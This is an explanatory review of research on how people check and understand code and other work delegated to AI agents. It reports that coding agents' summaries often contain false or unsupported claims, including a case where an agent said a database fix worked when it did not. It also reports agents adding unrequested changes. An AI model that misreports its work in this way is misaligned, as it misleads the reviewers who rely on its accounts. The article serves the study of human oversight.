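# What users notice and understand about work delegated to AI agents

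## From doing the work to checking it

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again until it has something to hand over. Delegation means giving an agent a whole task and getting finished work back, so the person who asked writes less and reviews more. Researchers have begun to study what these reviewers notice and how much they understand, mostly in programming and mostly since 2025.

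In a small example, a developer who maintains a sports club's website asks an agent for a form where organisers can enter a new tournament's name, host and dates, with a button that saves the entry and closes the form. A few minutes later, she has the site running with the new form in it. Next to it is a diff, a display of the lines an edit added, removed or changed, which here covers a few hundred lines across five files. The agent has also written a two-sentence summary saying that it added the form and connected the save button. She can accept or reject the work.

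The form comes from an experiment in *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), in which Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 11 students programming with AI. The screen resembles the one Balepur, Baumler and colleagues built for *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study in which 54 computer science students made a small web game.

The developer can judge the work from the running site, the diff and the agent's summary. The site shows how the form behaves only for the inputs she tries. Reading the diff would show her every changed line, but not what the agent left out. The summary is the agent's own account, which she can check only by going back to the site or the code.

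### Which decisions change hands

AI coding tools that came before agents left developers far more to do. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) dates AI autocomplete to GitHub Copilot in 2021 and chat assistants to ChatGPT in 2022. Agents that read, change and test whole codebases reached a milestone in 2024 with a product called Devin.

With autocomplete, the developer types the form herself, and accepts or rejects the tool's suggestions for the next line or two. With a chat assistant, she asks how to save a form and gets some code back, then has to work out where it goes, fit it to the names her site already uses, and run it. She may only half-read the code, but she still learns something about the site by finding where to paste it, a step that an agent does for her.

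*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) sorts tools by what the human still approves. The user approves every autocomplete suggestion before it goes in, individual commands or risky steps from a supervised agent, and only the finished outcome from a fully autonomous agent. The same product can sit at different levels depending on its settings. *Agentic Education* (2026), which describes the change as a shift from driver to reviewer, notes that Copilot and the code editor Cursor have both added agent modes. So "chat assistant" and "agent" are better understood as ways of working than as products.

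If the developer had written the form herself, she would have run into questions such as whether a tournament may end before it starts, whether two may have the same name, who may open the form, and what happens to a half-filled form when somebody closes it. The agent settles these questions, often sensibly, but nothing in the delivered work marks the answers as choices. The agent also decides when the job is finished. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how an agent that has determined its task is complete may submit the changes and write the summary of them. Agents sometimes also add things the task did not call for, as one student's agent did with board styling in the web game study.

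There is some evidence that people give up these decisions without knowing it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested SIDECAR, a tool that extracts an agent's decisions and shows them to the user. One participant said it revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about." Another, a designer with no coding background, saw real gaps in an algorithm her application used but thought they were irrelevant to her. These remarks come from a handful of people, but they show that users can either miss a decision entirely or see it and be happy to leave it alone.

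*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) similarly argues that the plans agents write before they start bury design decisions in successive, loosely structured drafts, which programmers review passively. The paper makes this argument to motivate a tool, so it is more a diagnosis than a measurement. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who intervened were mostly correcting an agent's misunderstanding of the task, and less often stopping a risky action. It concludes that developers' effort moves from writing code to deciding what to delegate and what to approve.

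### Correct, noticed, understood

Three questions about delegated work are easily confused: whether the work is correct, whether the reviewer noticed what is wrong with it, and whether the reviewer understands it.

When people do the work by hand, correctness, noticing and understanding tend to come together. Someone who has built a working form has usually hit several bugs on the way and can explain the result. Delegation separates the three. Correctness depends only on the work and its purpose. Noticing happens, or fails to happen, during the review. Understanding, which researchers also call comprehension, is the reviewer's ability to say what the work contains, why it works and what a change to it would do. Balepur and colleagues tested something very close to this by hiding the students' code and asking them which functions it contained, what a given piece was for, and how the website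 would behave if that piece were different.

Work can be correct without anyone understanding it. Suppose the developer accepts the tournament form because it passes all its automated tests. A month later an organiser asks why the site refuses a one-day tournament, and the developer has no idea where to look. If this happens with enough features, it creates what some call comprehension debt, a gap between what people understand of the system and what they need to understand to work on it. In the web game study, Balepur and colleagues found that how well a student's website met the requirements predicted almost nothing about how well the student understood it, after accounting for the student's background knowledge and the tool they had used.

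The most extreme example so far comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

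The communities applied four tests, which the Xena blog had set out on 12 November in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement has to match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code has to compile, it has to prove exactly that statement, and the proof has to be valid. The communities established validity by running the proof through several checkers, some of them written independently by outsiders. People had to read and agree on only the statement, a definition in Mathlib that experts had already vetted.

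*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes the proof as code that no human has read through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a page by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026), reports that a machine check of all 175,187 files found no errors. The page also includes Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offered a short derivation, and its abstract states that one estimate is not derived. So in early December mathematicians had a complete proof that nobody had read through, and the accounts written for people still had gaps. Knowing exactly which step is missing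 from Holtz's paper is also a kind of understanding, though the argument doesn't yet prove its conclusion.

This example is unusual because mathematicians had agreed beforehand, in exact terms, what a correct answer would be. Nobody has specified this for the tournament form, so somebody has to judge whether refusing one-day tournaments is a bug or a rule. That is normally the reviewer, who needs at least some understanding of the work to make that judgment.

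Users can also notice a problem without understanding it. One student in the *Vibe Paradox* experiment typed to the AI, "the save & exit button is not working". Anyone could find this fault by pressing the button, without knowing anything about the code. Schutz and colleagues did not measure comprehension, so the student may still have known the cause.

People who fully understand a piece of work still miss mistakes in it. A programmer who could explain every line of the date check can overlook a "less than" that should have been "less than or equal to", much as writers miss typos in their own letters.

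Understanding can matter even when the work is correct. In mathematics, many people would say it is the whole point. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." For software, the case is more practical. Balepur and colleagues argue that people who understand their code can keep working when the AI is unavailable, explain the work to others and prevent disasters such as a deleted database. They also grant that for a personal project made for fun, getting it done quickly may be enough. Their participants disagreed about how much understanding matters, and one asked why anybody should learn these things when the AI can build them. That question seems fair for a throwaway page, but much less so for a system that other people depend on.

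### Words for mistakes, and for not looking

An error of commission is something wrong in the delivered work. In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model. Xena recounts that OpenAI later retracted three of them because of a sign error, which a reader can point to on the page.

An error of omission is something the task required but the delivered work lacks. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes such errors in a project where an agent moved an old business program to new code. The agent carried over the rules that the old code spelled out as checks. It dropped others that the old code only implied, such as filters that kept some records out of a search and a rule that stopped users from deleting certain protected codes. Each line of the new code could look fine, so a reviewer would have to know the old rules and check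 for them to find what was missing.

A reviewer can catch a real error (a hit), overlook one (a miss), or flag sound work as wrong (a false alarm). Describing a reviewer's performance requires all three. If an agent delivers 100 changes and 5 contain an error, a reviewer who accepts everything unread makes 95 right calls, with no hits and no false alarms. A second reviewer who catches 4 of the 5 errors but wrongly flags 10 sound changes makes 89 right calls. Counting only right calls would rank the first reviewer higher, even though that person checked nothing. Missed omissions are harder to count because someone must first list everything the task required.

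Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list or an agent, to reduce the mental work that a task demands. There is nothing wrong with this in itself. McBurnett ran checking tools over all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's release and reports not understanding any of them, which is a sensible way to use a proof checker.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Schutz and colleagues take the idea from research on human operators, who come to rely on the automation they supervise and stop checking its output. A developer who doesn't read an agent's diff has offloaded some work, but she is complacent only if the agent gets such changes wrong often enough to warrant a check. She may not know how often that happens, and a researcher observing her may not either.

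### Bainbridge's operators

The worry behind this research goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers saw the human operator as unreliable and automated whatever they could. That left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Bainbridge argues that automation undermines both of those jobs. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing.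 In manual plants they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this.

People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm can replace this monitoring, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice and may need the most training. One suggested remedy is that, where a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if that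 makes it less efficient.

Not all of this applies to delegated work. A diff stays the same while the developer reviews it, so she can read it tomorrow, run it twice or ask a colleague. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display therefore barely applies to her. The Riemann case partly answers the question of who watches the alarm, because two of the checkers that the Lean and Mathlib communities used have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Few other kinds of work have comparable checkers.

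The points about skill and knowledge transfer more easily. Schutz and colleagues describe working with coding agents as what human factors researchers call supervisory control, which means instructing an automated system and monitoring it while it does the task. They cite Bainbridge on how hard that job is. Bainbridge was also concerned that the automated plants of 1983 were monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Many of the people who review agents' code today likewise learned to program by writing code themselves.

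## What people learn by reviewing work instead of doing it

If programmers learn by acting, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, people who review an agent's code should know it less well than people who write their own. Two experiments from 2026 tested something close to this with small programs, and both found a gap. Other studies found a smaller gap, or none distinguishable from chance.

### A game that students wrote or reviewed

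The web game study by Balepur and colleagues found the largest gap. In it, 54 students from two American colleges had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column.

Half the students had an agent, the open-source tool Aider running OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, which edited their files directly. It showed its edits as diffs that they could accept or reject, and summarized what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that used the same model but could not see their code. It explained syntax and gave generic snippets of a few lines, but was instructed to refuse to write the game. These students had to write most of the code themselves or adapt the snippets, so the study compares reviewing code with writing it more than it compares AI with no AI.

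After submitting the game, the students did two tasks they had not been warned about. They first answered 12 questions about their own code, which they could not see except for snippets shown in some questions. They then had 20 minutes to extend the game with a new way of winning (holding all four corners), coloured symbols and a reset button. Every student had only the chatbot for this second task.

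The students who used an agent finished the first game sooner, and their game met more of the requirements. They did much worse on questions about the code, except for one kind. The scores below are the share of correct answers.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, page elements and style rules does your code contain? | 0.701 | 0.793 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 0.593 | 0.960 |
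| What is this piece of code for? | 0.630 | 0.860 |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 0.741 | 0.750 |

One question showed students two snippets, one from their own game and one they had never seen, so guessing would score 0.5. Students who used an agent could barely tell which snippet came from their game, while students who used a chatbot almost never got it wrong. It isn't clear how much this matters, because either snippet would have worked, and a programmer can understand a system well without remembering which of two equivalent loops it uses.

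The results on questions about purpose are harder to dismiss, because the students could see the snippet and only had to work out what it did, for example that a function copies the current state of the board onto the screen. Students who used an agent still got more than a third of these questions wrong.

The two groups scored alike on the question about changes. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too easy, or that working with an agent may leave people understanding how their website behaves but not how its code works. The second explanation is plausible because the students who used an agent had played their game, and the instructions had told both groups its rules.

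The agent students also had more code to understand. Their main file averaged 125 lines, against 83 for the chatbot students, probably because they had finished more of the game. Within the agent group, students with shorter files tended to understand them better, so some of the gap may come from the amount of code rather than who wrote it. The gap remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how complete each game was, to check whether half-finished games had led to easier questions for the chatbot students.

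### Why the extensions came out even

The two groups scored about the same on the extension task, although students who understand their code less should have more trouble adding to it. This is seemingly because the agent had two opposite effects.

Balepur and colleagues separated the effects of the starting game and of understanding with a path model, a set of regressions that splits an overall effect into the different ways it might arise. They scored each student's extension from 0 to 1, as the share of 12 requirements met. The students who used an agent began with a better game, which raised their score by 0.177, or about 18 percentage points. They also understood the game less, which lowered it by 0.204. With a small remaining effect of +0.065, the total was +0.038, which is indistinguishable from zero.

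Starting with a better game helped partly because of how the scoring works. Several requirements fail automatically if the game lacks working turns or win detection, so a student whose first game lacked either had to add it before the four-corners rule could count.

The harm from weaker comprehension is less certain. The researchers could randomly assign the tools but not comprehension. Some students may have been better programmers in ways the background quiz missed, which would have raised both their comprehension and extension scores. The estimate of the total effect is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 24, so "about the same" does not rule out a real difference in either direction.

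### Agent users who understood more

The 27 students who used the agent handled its edits in different ways, and many used several, so they count more than once in the figures that follow. The seven who at some point accepted edits file by file averaged 0.777 on the comprehension questions. The six who let edits through by typing the next prompt, which accepted the last batch automatically, averaged 0.615. The 20 who pressed the button to accept everything averaged 0.664, and the 15 who rejected edits or changed them by hand scored about the same, at 0.661.

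Prompts showed a similar pattern. Of the 27 students, 25 pasted requirements from the task description into the agent, and they averaged 0.654. Nine students also translated requirements into code terms, for instance by naming the page element that should hold the status message, and they averaged 0.743. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 0.635, the lowest of any prompting style.

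These are correlations in very small groups. The students who accepted edits file by file started out knowing more, scoring 0.714 on the background quiz against 0.603 for those who accepted edits automatically. The pattern held after an adjustment for quiz scores, but careful reviewers may be careful people in general. The students who asked for explanations may have done so because they were already confused. Even the file-by-file reviewers understood their code less well than the average student who used a chatbot, so careful reviewing did not fully replace writing the code themselves.

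### Looking for bugs in one's own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured understanding by having people look for bugs instead of asking them questions. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The methods removed a trailing line break from a text, turned percentages into grades, and calculated invoices.

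Participants had to revise their code until it passed the researchers' tests. They believed the study was about code quality and efficiency. The experimenter then planted mutations, which are small deliberate bugs such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a reversed condition. The experimenter put four in each method participants had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants searched for the mutations by reading the code, without running it or using any other tool.

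| | Self-written | Chat-assisted | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated seconds per mutation found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| False alarms, as a share of everything marked | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Finds that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not reported |

The times come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and the person. The raw averages were 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds. Unseen code took about 2.7 times as long as self-written code, although one sentence in the paper reverses the two conditions and lists self-written code as taking 268% longer.

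Finding bugs was modestly harder in chat-assisted code than in self-written code. Participants needed about 22% less time per mutation in code they had written themselves, with a confidence interval of 1% to 38%. The chat assistant had cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. The typical participant saved ten minutes of programming, then spent an extra 30 seconds searching for bugs and missed about one more mutation in every twelve. For a single short method, this seems worthwhile if somebody else will catch the missed bug. Three participants thought the difference was negligible at this size but expected it to grow with larger tasks.

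The gap between chat-assisted and unseen code was bigger, so people do learn something from prompting, reading, pasting and testing, even when they haven't written the code. Some of that is just exposure, because participants had never seen the third method before they had to debug it.

A chat assistant also leaves people much more to do than an agent does. Participants moved the code into place themselves. Their assistant was Qwen3-32B, a small model, with reasoning switched off. When the researchers tried it on the grade calculator, all ten first attempts were wrong, so anyone who drew that task had to give it more help or repair the result. A developer who hands the whole job to a strong agent and gets working code back might know that code hardly better than code she has never seen. An exploratory analysis by Oertel and colleagues points in the same direction. Chat users were slower to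 find mutations if more of their final code came from the assistant and more of their prompts came straight from the task description.

### Studies that found less

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar sports website of 3,818 lines. The students added the first by hand and the second with GitHub Copilot, which offered both autocomplete and chat. They passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot, up from 4.2 by hand. Their scores on questions about the codebase were similar, at 52% by hand and 48% with Copilot. Eight students did worse with Copilot and seven did better, about the split expected by chance.

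The students always used the Copilot feature second, when they already knew the website. That familiarity should have raised their second score, so the fixed order may have masked a drop caused by the feature.

In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had 21 students add user registration to an online shop with almost 250 files. Eleven could use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), and ten could use only ordinary web pages. Afterwards the students sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions. The average score was 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without. The students then had to add a login function with no outside help. One student from the ChatGPT group and two from the other group succeeded.

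Alakmeh and colleagues argue that students differed widely in ways these averages don't show. They call eight of the students "AI-steered", meaning that these students tended to leave the understanding and planning to the AI. The eight averaged 0.36 on comprehension, about half the others' average. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used the comprehension results and sketches to group the students. Three of the eight did the registration task without ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused their poor understanding during the experiment. The AI-steered students may mostly be those who found the codebase difficult, with or without AI.

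A larger study, *More Code, Less Understanding?* by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, found a small but fairly clear drop in understanding when people used AI. It gave 69 students, researchers and professional developers two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes each. Participants could use any AI tools for one task and none for the other. The median completeness score was 35 out of 100 without AI and 84 with it. Participants then answered questions about the code they had just produced, with the code open in front of them. The median participant got 100% right without AI and 87.5% with it. After adjusting for the task and the person, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimate that using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 11.

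Results were much worse on one task, which asked master's students to write a set of automated tests from scratch. Those who used AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, against 93% for those who did not. AI also helped most with the work itself on this task. But only about a dozen students did it, split between the two conditions.

### Sample size, task or measure

Small samples alone could explain the null results. In the web game study, the gap averaged about 17 points across four kinds of question (67% against 84%). Scores in the study by Alakmeh and colleagues varied so much from person to person that groups of ten and eleven were too small to rule out a gap of that size, or a similar benefit from ChatGPT. The fifteen students in the study by Qiao and colleagues were also too few to rule out a moderate negative effect.

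The studies also used different measures, and the differences fit the results. The gap is widest where people had to recognise their own new code from memory. It is smaller where they could see the code, as in the bug hunt and in the study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues. It disappears, or becomes too small to detect, where the questions were mostly about an existing system that neither group had written. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, a typical solution took 70 or 80 lines. Writing them by hand teaches a student about those lines and the code they connect to, but little about the other 3,700 lines.

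The task matters too, because people who work by hand in a large codebase often get stuck. Only four of the ten students without ChatGPT finished the registration function. A student can spend an hour working on an error in one file and learn little about how the other files fit together. Both existing systems also came with help for all students, such as shop documentation that pointed them to the main files they needed.

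The two studies of large existing systems were also the two smallest, so it is not yet clear whether they found so little because they were small or because of their subject. Neither study showed that AI improved anyone's understanding of these systems, even though it got more of the work done. Ten of the 15 students in the study by Qiao and colleagues said that Copilot had not helped them understand the codebase.

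### Essays

The best-known experiment on documents is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Some used ChatGPT, some a search engine and some no tools. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity across brain networks involved in memory, attention and planning, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects lingered when they later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt", a term that software researchers now also use for comprehension debt.

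Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more conservative interpretation of the study's results. The claim about lingering effects needs one, since only 18 people took part in the last session. Weaker connectivity is also hard to interpret. It may only mean that writing an essay takes more mental work than prompting for one, which is unsurprising and doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed the writers.

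The finding that people remember less of an essay they paste in is easier to accept because it matches the results for code, where students who used agents struggled to recognise their own game. But remembering an essay's words is different from understanding its argument, just as recognising a loop is different from knowing what it is for.

Essays also differ from the reports and data analyses that people delegate at work. An essay's argument is on the page, but the conclusions of an analysis may depend on choices that don't appear in the finished text, such as which records to leave out. Someone who did the analysis by hand would have made those choices herself. Reviewing could therefore teach people even less about an analysis than about an essay, though this is a guess. Balepur and colleagues name data analysis as one of the areas where their test still needs repeating.

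### Why writing might teach more

One explanation is that people remember what they produce better than what they read. In the bug hunt, multiplying the averages suggests that participants found roughly 52 of every 100 mutations in self-written code by remembering the original, and another 36 by reasoning. In chat-assisted code, they found about 27 by memory and 53 by reasoning. The whole advantage of self-written code came from the bugs people found by memory. When they didn't remember the original, they could still find most of the bugs by reasoning, but it took them longer.

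Memory can't fully explain these results, though. The students who used agents did worse on questions about the purpose of snippets they could see, and AI users in the study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues did slightly worse even with all their code available. While answering, those AI users switched between files in the editor a median of 44 times, against 26 for participants without AI. They usually had more code to look through, but they also seem to have been looking up what they didn't remember, which helped them score almost as well as the other group.

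Another explanation is that people learn from the errors they meet and fix. Five participants in the bug hunt said this, including one who had "already made the mistakes, and then you knew what to look out for." This is believable, since a person who has once got the order of two steps wrong will check that order first. There is little other evidence for this in the experiments. In the web game study, the five students who debugged by describing problems to the agent averaged 0.692, only slightly above those who pasted in requirements, but the agent found and fixed the faults for them.

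Oertel and colleagues could have run a better test. The assistant kept getting the grade calculator wrong, so if people learn from errors, chat users should have understood that task unusually well. But the study's statistical model left out the interaction that would show whether they did, and with about a dozen chat users per task, the estimate would probably have been too uncertain to settle the question.

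People who write code themselves also have to make the design choices an agent would otherwise make, which may help them understand the code better. A few correlations fit this. Among the students who used an agent, those who translated the requirements into code terms had already chosen part of the solution, and they understood more of it. Among the students Qiao and colleagues observed using Copilot, the half with better comprehension more often went straight from the task description to writing code. They also returned to look at code they had written about 11 times on average, compared with 2 for the other half, and spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24%. Eight participants in the bug hunt, most of them less experienced, said they understood the generated code less well because it differed from what they had expected or would have written.

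People who leave such choices to the AI also feel that the result is less theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT called 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% for students who had only Google. Students may feel that code is their own without understanding it, however. The causation behind all these correlations could also run the other way, because students who already understand more are better able to make their own choices.

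Some of the benefit of writing code may come from spending more time with it. In the bug hunt, people who wrote a method alone spent ten more minutes with it than people who used the assistant, and in the web game study, the chatbot students took longer than the agent students. Neither experiment had reviewers use the time they saved to study the code. The students in the study by Qiao and colleagues had half an hour for each feature, with or without Copilot. Most were far from passing every test, so they probably used most of that time in both conditions, and they showed no clear gap between the two. This result is consistent with the time explanation, but several other features of the study could also account for it.

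Finally, people may remember less of delegated work because they don't expect to need it. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), a psychology paper by Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, reports three experiments with 172 people each. As Oertel and colleagues summarise them, people who offloaded more of a task did it better but did worse on a surprise memory test. When the researchers told people about the test in advance and made them offload, the memory deficit almost disappeared. People who offload may therefore usually remember less largely because they don't try to learn.

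This matters for the studies of code because both main experiments kept their tests secret. Only 16% of the students in the web game study had expected to extend their game. These experiments measured what reviewers learn without trying, which could be much less than they would learn if they tried. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, by contrast, everyone had already taken one comprehension test before starting with Copilot and could easily have guessed that another was coming, which may be one more reason the study found so little difference.

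Relying heavily on this comparison would be risky, because a memory test is much simpler than questions about why a program works, and reading a diff closely takes effort even for someone who expects an exam. Three participants in the bug hunt were certain that nobody can understand generated code as well as their own, however hard they try, especially when the code is complex. Repeating the web game study with students who know about the questions beforehand would show whether the three participants are right.

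## How people actually check what an agent delivers

The developer with the new tournament form can check it in at least seven ways before she accepts it. The table lists them roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the running result | Faults that appear for the inputs she tries, such as a dead button | Inputs she doesn't try, and good-looking results from a bad method |
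| Read the agent's summary | What the agent reports having changed and tested | Anything the agent misreports or leaves out |
| Run tests | Failures in behaviour that a test covers | Behaviour that no test covers, and mistakes in the tests |
| Read the diff | Every changed line, including changes she didn't ask for | Missing content, effects on unchanged code, and commands the agent ran |
| Trace the logic | Why the result comes out as it does, and whether the method suits the purpose | Steps she skips or misreads |
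| Ask a second agent | Problems she would not have thought to look for | Local rules and intentions that nobody wrote down |
| Redo a part independently | Differences between her answer and the agent's | Parts she doesn't redo, and mistakes she shares with the agent |

### What the checks miss

People may be tempted to read only an agent's summary, which takes seconds, but the summary can contain false or unsupported claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one such claim in 37% of the reports. Some of the work behind those reports may still have been fine, because a claim that a fix worked counted as unsupported if nothing in the agent's records established it.

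In one session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code was discarding every instruction to create a table because each one began with a comment. A quick look at the diff might well have reassured the user, since the agent had added the code it described, but restarting the server exposed the fault immediately.

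Tests can also miss faults. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent fixed a bug, then reviewed its fix and changed it. Both changed versions failed the test for the bug but passed all the tests that had passed before the job began (40 in one case, 25 in the other). A developer who ran only those older tests would have seen nothing wrong. New tests help, but if the agent misunderstood the task and writes the tests itself, they may reflect the same misunderstanding.

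Many developers find it hard to review the diffs agents produce. Among those surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. A diff lists changed lines but doesn't show how they connect to the rest of the program. *Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool that draws these connections. Participants used the drawings to check that an agent had changed only what they expected, and some noticed side effects elsewhere in the program. These are users' experiences with one tool, so they don't show how often reviewers would have missed the same problems in an ordinary diff.

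Tracing an agent's steps can take longer than doing the job. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked them which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person with a list of birthplaces and a map could probably have answered the question in less time than it takes to read the log.

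A second agent can do this reading instead. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, so telling the second agent exactly what to look for seems to help.

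Second agents did worse at general code review. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) found that all the review tools it tested scored well below human reviewers, even though the tools often wrote more comments. In one case, a human reviewer had asked for a different way of detecting where the program was running, to match the rest of the project. That convention is obvious to the project's maintainers but hard to infer from the change alone. The comparison probably favours humans, because the benchmark rewards comments that lead to fixes for issues the human reviewers raised. A tool would get little credit for finding a real problem they had missed.

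Asking the same agent to check its work again may not help. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* reports that a Claude model had solved 33 of 44 programming tasks after its first attempt and 32 after an ordinary second review. The review started from the same conversation as the first attempt, so it was hardly independent.

### Students with an agent and with a chat assistant

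The *Vibe Paradox* experiment provides the best direct record of which checks people choose. Schutz and colleagues recorded 11 students, each in two 20-minute sessions. Each student used Cursor's agent in one session and the chat assistant GitHub Copilot Chat in the other. They worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar sports website in the other, with tools randomly assigned to projects.

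Schutz and colleagues identified 187 cycles in the sessions. A cycle ran from one spell of prompt writing to the next, and it counted only if the student checked the running app, the AI's output or the code in between.

| Share of cycles in which students... | Agent | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| read code, on their own project | 29% | 73% |
| read code, on the unfamiliar website | 34% | 62% |
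| viewed the running app | 83% | 47% |

Students using the chat assistant most often went from the prompt to the AI's output and then to the code. With the agent, they most often went straight from the prompt to the app, which happened in 28% of cycles. When they read the agent's output, they went on to the app half the time and to the code about a third of the time.

Students clearly relied more on the app when they used the agent, but the difference in code reading is harder to interpret. Chat assistant users have to read code to find where a change goes, and the recordings don't distinguish that reading from checking. Schutz and colleagues also counted diffs as AI output rather than code, so a student who read only the agent's diff, however carefully, would not appear in the first two rows.

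The tasks also suited checking the work in the app. On the unfamiliar website, students had screenshots of how the finished form should look, so comparing the app with them was a sensible way to start. Schutz and colleagues found no significant difference in how much of the work students completed with each tool. They did not measure comprehension, so we can't tell from the experiment whether students who skipped the code understood less of it.

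The students also wore EEG headsets, which record electrical activity from the scalp. The readings suggested a higher mental load with the agent than with the chat assistant. The load was highest when students used the agent on their own projects, but only three students had usable readings for that combination. Another measure was meant to show whether students felt drawn towards the work or away from it. With the chat assistant, the readings leaned towards the work on students' own projects and often swung strongly in either direction on the unfamiliar website. With the agent, they stayed close to neutral on both, which Schutz and colleagues interpret as indifference to the outcome. This is a lot to conclude from noisy signals in so few people. The two tools also differed in their editor and default model, which may explain some of the differences in the readings.

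Developers usually report less work with an agent. In *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), 24 developers worked on unfamiliar code with either Copilot's chat mode or its agent mode. Agent mode cut average completion time by 62% and self-rated workload by 57%, but did not significantly improve the code's correctness. Appelt and Glauben also saw developers shift from active collaboration to passive supervision.

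The EEG result and the workload ratings can both be right, because a shorter job can take less work overall and still be more demanding from moment to moment. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

### What developers say they check

Working developers say they check agents' work more thoroughly than the students' recordings would suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they understand agents and decide what to let them do. In the survey, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes by hand, 67.0% said they check its reasoning, logs or record of steps, and 39.1% said they use another tool or agent to check it.

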